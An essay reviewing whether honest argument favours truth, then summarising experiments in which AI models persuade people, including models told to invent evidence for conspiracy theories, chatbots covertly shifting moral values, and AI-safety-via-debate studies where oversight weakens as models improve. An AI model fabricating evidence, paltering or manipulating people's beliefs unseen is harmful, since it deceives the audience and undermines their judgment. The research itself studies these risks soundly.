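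One might answer that good causes win more fights because they attract more supporters, as antifascism has attracted more than fascism. Alexander replied that antifascists did not become the majority by fighting. Most people had already rejected fascism because fascists kill people, he argued, so the antifascists' greater numbers were a result of persuasion.

He thought logical debate was different because, done properly, it can only prove things that are true. But a valid argument guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true. The premise that only human pain matters implies that a hen's pain does not, but the advocate and her colleague disagree about that premise. Debate favours the truth only if people have some ability to recognise true premises, and Peirce doubted that they do in moral matters. Alexander assumes they have a little of this ability. He compares the mind to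 a delicate instrument taking readings in a hurricane, and hopes that the errors of many trustworthy people will cancel out. As with Condorcet's voters, this works only if they do not all make the same error.

Alexander's claim applies only to debate under good conditions. Two people with opposing views must talk voluntarily, and each must accept that the other may have something to teach them. They should stick to one subject, with no audience cheering them on. He thought hardly anyone had debated this way before the 2016 American election, so nobody could say it had failed.

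His own evidence came from readers' comments on an essay he wrote against Donald Trump. Several Trump supporters said it had moved them, though not enough to change their vote. Two readers who had leaned towards Hillary Clinton said other people's comments had almost persuaded them to support Trump. These readers had chosen a blog known for long arguments, so their comments are weak evidence about other voters. They also moved in opposite directions, so the arguments cannot have moved all of them towards the better choice.

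Debate of this kind is slow, but Alexander pointed out that persuading 2% of voters would have reversed three of the previous four presidential elections. A misleading advertisement that persuaded as many voters would have had the same effect.

### Techniques that may favour the truth

Evidence that others can check makes a false claim easier to expose. Alexander once refuted an article whose author showed how he had calculated a false statistic about rape. Alexander admitted on Slate Star Codex that if the author had simply cited an obscure report, he would not have bothered to look for it. Checkable evidence therefore favours the truth only where audiences distrust people who do not show how they reached their claims.

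In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had found that correcting people's false beliefs could make them hold those beliefs more firmly, and Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood had found the opposite. According to Slate Star Codex, all four then agreed on methods for a bigger study, ran it together and checked the results independently. They found that corrections generally did not backfire. Neither pair could choose a method that suited its own theory or easily dismiss the result. The advocate and a farm scientist could collaborate this way on factual questions about hens, but not on moral ones.

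People who bet on their beliefs, or publish predictions, lose money or credibility when they are wrong. The page *Asymmetric institution* on Issa Rice's wiki lists betting alongside replicated science, but warns that someone with a good record can still later say false things. The advocate might predict how many egg farms will close within five years of a ban on cages. If she is far off, her audience should trust her less about economics, though she may still be right about cages.

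Before answering her colleague's case, she could also restate it until he agrees that she has it right. A view that looks good only when compared with a caricature of its rival will then look worse. This is a weaker test than a bet, because a clever person can describe an opposing view perfectly and still be wrong to reject it.

Alexander doubts that software can do much to improve debate. In a post read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), he says he has seen a dozen such projects fail, and that real debates almost never break down into the premises and conclusions that an argument map needs. Joyce replies for the Society Library, which makes such maps, in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*. Joyce has made or examined about 168 of these projects and agrees with Alexander about most of them, but thinks he overlooks other uses for maps.

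One can test whether a technique is asymmetric by letting the other side use it. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (Samin, 2025) describes a chatbot meant to persuade people that AI could kill everyone. It builds on Samin's practice of working out which information a person lacks and supplying it. Samin reports only how helpful 24 users found the chatbot's answers. A chatbot designed to reassure people might have scored just as well, so the ratings don't show whether the technique favours the truth, though it sounds as if it should. Other researchers have directly compared AI arguments for true and false claims.

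### When argument favours the wrong side

By 2019, in Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, Alexander worried that more reasoning could sometimes lead people further from the truth. He recalled thinking at 15 that minimum wages obviously helped the poor, at 20 that they obviously hurt them, and at 25 that they probably helped after all. By 30 he had read contradictory reviews of the research and no longer knew. If the easy arguments mostly point one way and the difficult ones the other, someone who studies the question sincerely may become more wrong before becoming right.

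Some good practices are also hard to defend. Alexander, a psychiatrist, found it easy to get autistic patients to admit that they had no good reason for their repetitive movements. Patients who lost this argument ended up hating the psychiatrist. The movements probably helped them, but few could explain how.

Alexander's society-wide example is Britain around 1900. He says that the more economics and social science people knew, the more likely they were to be socialists. Many poorer and less educated people opposed communism out of loyalty to king, country or God, and he thinks they were right. The best economic arguments against central planning came about 25 years later. The example is loose, because Alexander quotes a socialist, Edward Pease, but judges communism. He also admits that tradition may have been right only by luck. The example still shows how a debate can go wrong when one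 side has not yet found its best arguments. He recommends leaving unpopular opinions alone for a while to see whether they become easier to defend.

Alexander explicitly rejects using his argument to support the long tradition of eating meat, though the farmers' spokesman might take it that way. Traditions survive because they are good at spreading, and eating meat spread because meat was a good source of calories, regardless of how much the animals suffered.

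Two days later, Davis Kingsley published another objection, which LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* summarises as a warning that a technique can be asymmetric in favour of the wrong side. Advertising favours people with money, long meetings favour people with free time, and a rule against showing anger favours people with the least to be angry about. People also tend to support the procedures they are good at, often without noticing, so an advocate who argues well should be a little suspicious of her own belief that argument is the fairest way to settle disputes.

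### A toy game with two advocates

The following figures are invented. Suppose the advocate and the farmers' spokesman compete for an audience of 100 people. If both are honest, or both manipulate, each wins over 50. If only one manipulates, the manipulator wins over 70 and the honest speaker 30. But if the audience catches the lone manipulator, the manipulator wins over 10 and the honest speaker 90.

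Let *q* be the chance that the audience catches a lone manipulator. On average, that speaker gets

70(1 − *q*) + 10*q* = 70 − 60*q*

and the honest speaker gets the rest, 30 + 60*q*. The advocate's average share is therefore:

| | Spokesman is honest | Spokesman manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate is honest | 50 | 30 + 60*q* |
| Advocate manipulates | 70 − 60*q* | 50 |

Whether the spokesman is honest or manipulates, she does better by being honest only if *q*, the chance that the audience catches a manipulator, is above one third. If he is honest, she averages 50 people by being honest and 70 − 60*q* by manipulating. If he manipulates, she averages 30 + 60*q* by being honest and 50 by manipulating. When *q* is 20%, a lone manipulator averages 58 people and an honest rival 42. When *q* is 50%, the manipulator averages 40 and the rival 60.

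In this game, an opponent's manipulation gives a speaker no reason to manipulate in return. If *q* is high enough to make her honest against an honest opponent, it is high enough to make her honest against a dishonest one. But the game differs from Alexander's religious war because the speakers gain nothing from a truce. They get 50 each whether both are honest or both manipulate, and only the audience is worse off when both manipulate.

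A truce becomes attractive if honest debate tends to favour the truth. Suppose two manipulators would split 100 people evenly, but in an honest debate whoever is right gets 60 and the other gets 40. A speaker who is 80% sure of being right then expects to get 56 people from an honest debate. Both speakers can be that sure, so both can prefer honesty, even though one of them will get only 40.

Alexander tells a parable on Slate Star Codex about a similar bargain. A psychiatrist has a patient who believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. She proposes that they both take the medication, and he agrees, because he thinks it will cure her. (Half the time, Alexander adds, it does.)

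The bargain may not hold once a speaker notices that he is losing. Someone who gets only 40 people by honest argument does better by manipulating while his rival stays honest, unless *q* is above 50%. If *q* is 40%, he will average 46 by manipulating. His rival, who is right, will average 54 if she stays honest and only 50 if she copies him. She still does better by staying honest, but she wins by less than if he had been honest too.

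### What restraint protects

The game covers a single debate, but advocates usually face the same people again. Suppose an advocate manipulates once against an honest rival, and the audience has only a 5% chance of catching her. She then has a 95% chance of gaining 20 people and a 5% chance of losing 40. If she would lose them in only one debate, she comes out ahead on average. But if people who catch her distrust her for ten debates, and she loses 40 in each, her average loss is 20 people, which exceeds her average gain of 19.

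In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives reasons to expect heavier penalties for cheating that is hard to detect. He writes for consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. If people catch a certain kind of cheating 5% of the time instead of 50%, they need a penalty ten times as large to deter it. They also see fewer cases of it, so they learn more about someone's character from each one. When Christiano considers an action, he imagines that choosing it would let everyone know he is the kind of person who chooses it. If the advocate did the same, she would consider the harm done if her audience had known all along that she would invent a study to help hens.

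Christiano does not treat honesty as absolute, and would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give away a secret. Hoffman, in *Taking integrity literally*, objects that the test gives too much weight to whoever is watching. In Hoffman's example, someone thinking of hiding Anne Frank's family should give no moral weight to his Nazi neighbours' disappointment in him. Hoffman would rather people build habits of honesty for places where most people are friendly, and recognise when a society has become so hostile that they owe it much less cooperation.

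Restraint also keeps allies. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* argues that people more easily trust someone who abhors lying than someone who is honest only to protect a reputation. Alexander argued in 2014 that if a group lets one member lie for a good cause, others will soon ask for the same exception, and some of the rest will leave.

An advocate who lies also learns less from winning. Lies about hens may work as well for a wrong view as for a right one. If they do, winning by lying is no evidence that she is right, and neither is winning by force.

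### Between surrender and imitation

The advocate can answer an invented study by showing it is invented. In the toy game, raising the chance of catching a lone manipulator from 20% to 40% lowers that speaker's average from 58 people to 46. The research by Nyhan, Reifler, Porter and Wood suggests that corrections usually do not make matters worse. But a liar can also accuse honest people of lying, so exposing liars helps the truth only if accusers have to produce evidence.

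She can also answer the spokesman's real arguments, and she need not be gentle. Alfour (2023), in *For Civilization and Against Niceness*, complains that Alexander's 2014 essay confuses breaking the norms of civilisation with merely being unpleasant. Telling a farmer that his barns are cruel is unpleasant, but it breaks no rule of fair debate if she believes it and can defend it.

Opponents can agree on rules even if they agree on little else. Hoffman notes that enemies at war still cooperate to limit the conflict and keep communication open for a surrender. The advocate and the farmers' association could agree to publish the data behind every figure they use and let a statistician they both trust check the figures.

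Agreements may need penalties, and Alexander discusses who should impose them in Slate Star Codex's *Be Nice, At Least Until You Can Coordinate Meanness* (2016). A man who thinks someone has libelled him could gather some friends and beat that person up, or he could go to court. Both punish libel, but people can read the law in advance and learn how to avoid breaking it. Shared penalties are also rarer, because many people have to agree to them first. Alexander treats such agreement as a minimum standard and does not think it makes every legal punishment just. By that standard, the advocate may campaign for fines on false claims about farms, including any she makes, but she may not harass the spokesman on her own authority.

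Christiano has become more cautious about punishment too. In 2016 he was willing to harm people who had wronged him thinking they would face no consequences, even if he gained nothing directly. In 2022 he was mostly unwilling to, unless they had accepted the risk beforehand, for instance by signing a contract or putting down a deposit. The farmers and the animal campaigners could each put down a deposit they would lose if the statistician caught them inventing figures.

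### The case for answering in kind

Honest advocates are at a disadvantage when manipulators usually escape detection. If a manipulator has a 20% chance of being detected, an honest advocate facing him wins an average of 42 people out of 100, while copying him would win her 50. If a vote on banning cages depends on those eight people, the hens stay in cages because she was honest. Her restraint also doesn't preserve a truce if the other side has already abandoned it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's current blog, remarked that a small sect like the early Christians could easily preach unilateral disarmament because it had no effect on military policy.

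Alexander accepts part of this case. In 2017 he wrote that people should use symmetric weapons, if only because the other side will, but should not mistake them for a long-term solution. This does not contradict his 2014 essay, where he refused to allow exceptions, because there he was ruling out lies, insults and harassment. Many symmetric weapons, such as an accurate and moving film about hens, involve none of these.

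Lies are harder to justify. In *What Deontological Bars?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander looks for a principle behind rules that people should keep even when breaking them seems likely to do good. He was prompted by a dispute within the AI safety movement over whether its members may support the less reckless AI companies or run mass political campaigns. He suggests that people should not do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless holding back would let an enemy take advantage of them. This exception allows Ukraine to keep an army, but it does not allow Alexander to spread misinformation on his blog just because other bloggers do, since they are not attacking him and he can survive without copying them.

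This principle protects the advocate less than it protects a blogger, because her opponent's lies are aimed at her cause. Alexander thinks losing 10% of his subscriptions or votes to less honest rivals would not justify breaking a norm, but he cannot say how large a loss would, and he is not sure that any would.

The person who judges whether the loss is large enough to justify breaking the rule is also the person who wants to break it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* argued that such rules exist to override people's own conclusions, including the conclusion that the rule is wrong in this case. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten proposed disarming when others will and never escalating first. In a long public dispute, though, each side can usually find an earlier lie by the other and claim that the other escalated first.

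The comparison with war also leaves out who gets hurt. A soldier who shoots back hits the enemy, and someone who lies to protect a family hiding in the attic deceives the people hunting them. But an advocate who responds to an invented study by inventing another deceives the audience, most of whom have done nothing to her and whose honest judgment she needs.

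## Experiments on whether AI argues better for truth than for falsehood

A made-up study helps an advocate only if her audience believes it. AI models can argue fluently for either side of a question, so researchers can now test how readily people believe false arguments.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Those who rated it between 25 and 75 then discussed the theory by text with an AI model, usually for five to ten minutes, and rated it again. The researchers chose at random whether to tell the model to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory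 nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed and was allowed to invent evidence. Among the 1,092 participants, average belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from an advantage of about one point for truth to an advantage of about four points for falsehood, so a large advantage for truth is unlikely.

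Participants also rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one, and their trust in AI rose more. One likely reason is that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model arguing against a theory had to contradict their judgment.

A second experiment, with 814 people, used the ordinary GPT-4o, and its safeguards made little difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to. Belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points when the model was told to argue for it and fell by 12.9 points when it was told to argue against it.

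The truth had one advantage that doesn't appear in the averages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The case for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some truth to it, while the case against led a smaller number to give theirs up more completely.

Corrections also worked. After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told everyone who had heard the argument that the AI might have misled them, and a second AI conversation then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about six points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, 99% confident after the first conversation and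 10% confident after the correction. But these corrections came within minutes and began by admitting the deception, while someone misled outside a laboratory may never receive a correction.

The fourth experiment measured what 1,272 participants would tell others. They wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against a theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and xAI's Grok 4 argued for a theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by only about nine points, which could be chance, although both had raised private belief by more than 20 points.

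Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, a false view may pass from an AI to a person more easily than from that person to friends. The same caution could also keep people from sharing a true view that is embarrassing to voice, as Mill thought stigma did in England in his time.

### Evidence, whether real or invented

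The models seem to persuade mainly by giving people evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this by removing other possible causes of persuasion one at a time. Their two experiments involved 2,193 Americans, nearly all of whom thought a conspiracy theory was more likely true than false. The AI always argued against the theory.

In the first experiment, a standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. The effect was about as large when the researchers warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or told the model to inform people instead of persuading them. It was also about as large when they told the model to keep its replies short, which halved their length. But when they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it used stories and emotional appeals, and belief fell by only 3.8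 points. In the second experiment, one message tailored to the participant had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The experiments could detect only fairly large differences, so friendliness or length may still matter a little.

These results suggest that people respond to reasons more than one would expect from Stark's account of conversion through friendship. They do not show that people respond to truth, because an invented fact can persuade a listener who cannot check it. When the unrestricted GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories, about a quarter of its checkable supporting claims were false, but it still persuaded people. The farmers' spokesman could win over an audience with an invented study for the same reason the advocate could with a real one.

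In their third conspiracy experiment, with 818 people, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%. Belief now rose by only 4.6 points when the model argued for a theory but still fell by 11.0 when it argued against one, giving truth an advantage of about six points.

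Part of it came from the model failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was instructed to. Often it began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. Even when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of what it had been in the second experiment. The researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment, so that comparison is less reliable than the one between the two sides within the third experiment.

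Some developers may build in a similar restriction. The fourth experiment allowed four of the most advanced models at the time to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Share of its supporting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +21 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14 | 4% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. Costello and colleagues conclude that developers can make a powerful model favour accurate beliefs, but only if they do so deliberately. Someone who wants to deceive people can also switch models if one is unhelpful.

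### True claims that mislead

Even the model told to be accurate made people somewhat more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. Although it could not invent evidence, it could choose which true facts to mention. Psychologists call the use of true statements to mislead "paltering". A model might mention suggestive facts without their ordinary explanation, or place two true claims side by side so that the listener infers a false connection.

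The farmers' spokesman and the advocate could both mislead people with true statements. The advocate might say that 1,000 hens died at one farm last month without adding that the farm keeps a million. A fact-checker would have to mark her sentence true. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the models still raised belief in conspiracy theories by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 in the third.

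A rule against false statements therefore helps truth somewhat, but a skilled speaker can still mislead easily. As in Milgrom and Roberts's model, the listener then needs to be suspicious of what the speaker leaves out or to hear from an opponent. Participants in the conspiracy experiments heard from no opponent until the correction.

### Confidence and feedback

People might learn to protect themselves by noticing which advisers are usually wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that had a definite answer, such as whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants answered 30 such questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI model, that argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned.

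In the first three experiments, the adviser was right about all of the first four questions for some participants and wrong about all four for others. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants who talked with the AI adopted its answer to that question.

| Participants | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
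|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, told the correct answers as they went | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, not told | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, told the correct answers as they went | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, not told | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, a bad record did not make people more wary of the adviser (the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance). With feedback, people grew more wary, but most of those who were unsure still followed the AI on the fifth question after watching it get four wrong. People were also poor at telling whether a bad adviser was mistaken or had instructions to mislead them.

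Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage, but mainly among people who were already confident. By their estimate, an AI arguing with someone 50% confident in an answer succeeded 83% of the time when arguing for the truth and 82% when arguing for a falsehood. With someone 90% confident, it succeeded 77% and 60% of the time. The gap was wider mostly because people who were confident and right were harder to persuade. The advantage therefore helps people keep true beliefs they already hold firmly more than it helps them replace false ones. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

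The advantage appeared only in conversation. When the adviser stated an answer without arguing for it, people were no more likely to accept a true answer than a false one. Discussion may have exposed weak points in the false positions. Some were very hard to defend, such as the claim that a sourdough starter doubling in size daily reaches half its tenth-day size on day five (it does so on day nine). An AI assigned to defend that claim gave up 54% of the time.

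In the fourth experiment, some of the advisers were other participants. They succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. The AI's gap could be due to chance, and the experiment could not establish that it was smaller than the human gap. If these rates applied to the debates of the animal advocate, who gave herself a 30% chance of being right, winning one herself should raise her confidence to about 46%, while having an AI win it for her should raise it only to about 35%.

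People did worst when arguing for a false answer that they had themselves rejected, succeeding only 26% of the time. If most people find it hard to argue well for something they think is false, that difficulty has protected audiences from some lies, and AI models may not have it. It is also unclear whether truth itself helped the AI, because the model would usually have given the true answer to these questions anyway. It may argue better for whatever answer it would give unprompted, true or false.

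### Debate between two AI models

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debates between models to train AI systems for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two models take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. A judge who could not find the flaw in a long answer alone may recognise it once the opposing model points it out.

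The proposal is based on complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are to solve. A judge with limited time can check answers to problems in a class called NP, where each correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to verify, such as a completed sudoku. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could decide any question in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE includes questions about who would win certain long games. The judge could not examine every possible game, but if both debaters play their best moves, the judge has only one game to check.

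This result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes in checking. In a first experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Letting two competing agents choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Later experiments with language models had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. Training the debaters to be more persuasive helped further. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that without such hidden information, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025),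 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on disputed factual claims about COVID-19. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

Carro and colleagues tested human judges on unfamiliar facts about science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Among judges who read a debate between two copies of the same model, the share who chose the correct answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the truth half the time, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had started ten points lower, so it finished only nine points ahead.

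When small groups of judges voted after the debate, with more weight given to confident judges, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate added no measurable improvement. These results fit Condorcet's theorem, in which a majority gains most from people who judge independently.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels of copies of one model, a judge in the minority was somewhat more likely to abandon a correct answer than an incorrect one. The opposite was true in panels of different models, perhaps because their members did not all make the same mistakes.

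Debate may also help less as AI becomes more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four contests in which a weaker AI system tried to oversee a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate of the four, but success rates fell in every contest as the stronger system improved.

Rhetoric also sways judges when an opponent can reply. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. Rhetorical devices moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards whichever side used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. An organiser can correct for speaking order by running each debate in both orders, but it is harder to stop one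 side from being better at rhetoric.

### From factual questions to moral ones

Every experiment described so far used questions with known answers, or at least claims that could be fact-checked. Researchers have no such check for moral questions, such as how much a hen's pain matters, so they cannot measure a truth advantage for them in the same way. They can measure whether AI arguments for opposing moral views both persuade people.

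Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules that people should not break, and the other, a utilitarian, from whatever produces the most well-being overall. In the first experiment, 124 participants judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own, then judged them again a week later while discussing each one with one of the chatbots. Participants moved towards their chatbot's view, giving more weight either to rules or to consequences. The two shifts were about equally large, and both were still visible two weeks later, although the shift towards rules had partly faded. In a second experiment, such shifts also affected people's opinions of public policies.

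If the two theories conflict and at most one is correct, the chatbots' similar success in promoting them suggests that one-sided moral argument by AI is not much more persuasive when its conclusion is true. This evidence is weaker than that from the conspiracy experiments, because each chatbot strengthened one way of thinking without weakening the other. Participants may have learned to notice considerations they had overlooked, which could be an improvement whichever theory is right.

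Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that a chatbot could make the same people more lenient about some acts and stricter about others. The 53 participants rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, from 1 to 9. The chatbot argued for leniency about acts a participant had rated above 5 and for strictness about those rated below 5. High ratings fell by about 0.4 points on average and low ratings rose by about 1.3, and both changes lasted two weeks. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that avoided moral topics, so they may not have noticed its influence. The study was small. Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, but the researchers report further analyses that ruled this out as the explanation.

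Telling an AI to use only accurate information would do little to settle which of Lyu and colleagues' chatbots is right, because a moral dilemma already states the facts, and both chatbots could accept all of them and still recommend different actions. In the detective debates, judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the other judges. A debate between two AI models might help people interpret physical evidence about hens, but the models would have no physical evidence to cite on how much the hens' pain matters.

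Jones and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to politics and ethics, where people's views are often part of their identity. Strong moral convictions might make people harder to mislead than the participants were about billiard balls, but also harder to correct. The participants learned to distrust a bad adviser only when someone showed them the right answers. If someone asked an AI for moral advice every day and it was always wrong, nobody could show them the answers that would teach them to distrust it.

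## AI against expert human persuaders

In Jones and colleagues' experiment, AI models out-argued ordinary participants, but skilled speakers might have done better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

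### Laypeople, champion debaters and canvassers

To find good human persuaders, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 laypeople and invited about the best tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Another 19 persuaders were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations each. The best performer in each of these groups won £1,000.

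| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

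Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed how much each of their past conversations had persuaded the listener and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were only about one point more persuasive, which could be chance. They still trailed the AI in the same experiment by 4.1 points.

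Restricting the AI worked better. Its advantage had come from writing far more in the same conversation. It normally wrote about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

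In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. People gave about 21 pence more than the control group after talking to an AI, and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser. In the Forethought article *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) doubts that this would hold for larger gifts. Giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than agreeing to pay £10 a month.

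### The number of claims, true or false

The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 sets of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the sets, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

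Listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was correlated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own. The slower AI also wrote fewer words and gave people more time to think of objections. But the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words, and slowing the AI lowered people's ratings of its arguments more than it lowered their sense of being understood.

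It is also unclear why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about. Either way, people are responding to reasons, though some of the reasons are false. But people may also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The farmers' spokesman could then win over an audience with 37 weak claims about hens, which the animal advocate would need an hour to answer.

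### Training models to persuade

The AI in these experiments followed an instruction to supply information, which had worked best in an earlier, larger study. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. A model told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than one simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Giving it personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

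The researchers also trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The team then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* likewise reports that the chatbots' arguments tended to become less accurate as they included more information.

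A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods without anyone deciding to lie. If its staff tried several chatbots and kept the one that persuaded the most people, they might well choose one that made more things up. To avoid this, the campaign would have to check accuracy separately and accept a less persuasive chatbot, much as Costello and colleagues' model promoted conspiracy theories less effectively when told to be truthful.

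### How long the effects last

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants to rate the same proposals again, and 2,782 did. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the human conversations had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

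The 2025 study found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month, so much of the loss seems to come early. Even a small lasting effect suggests that people were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But someone who moves 13 points towards a view in an afternoon and loses 11 of them by the following summer has hardly adopted a new value. Early Christian converts had friends and a congregation to reinforce their new belief. Daily conversations with a chatbot might do something similar, but these experiments did not test repeated conversations on the same subject.

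### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A field experiment by Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to everyday use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

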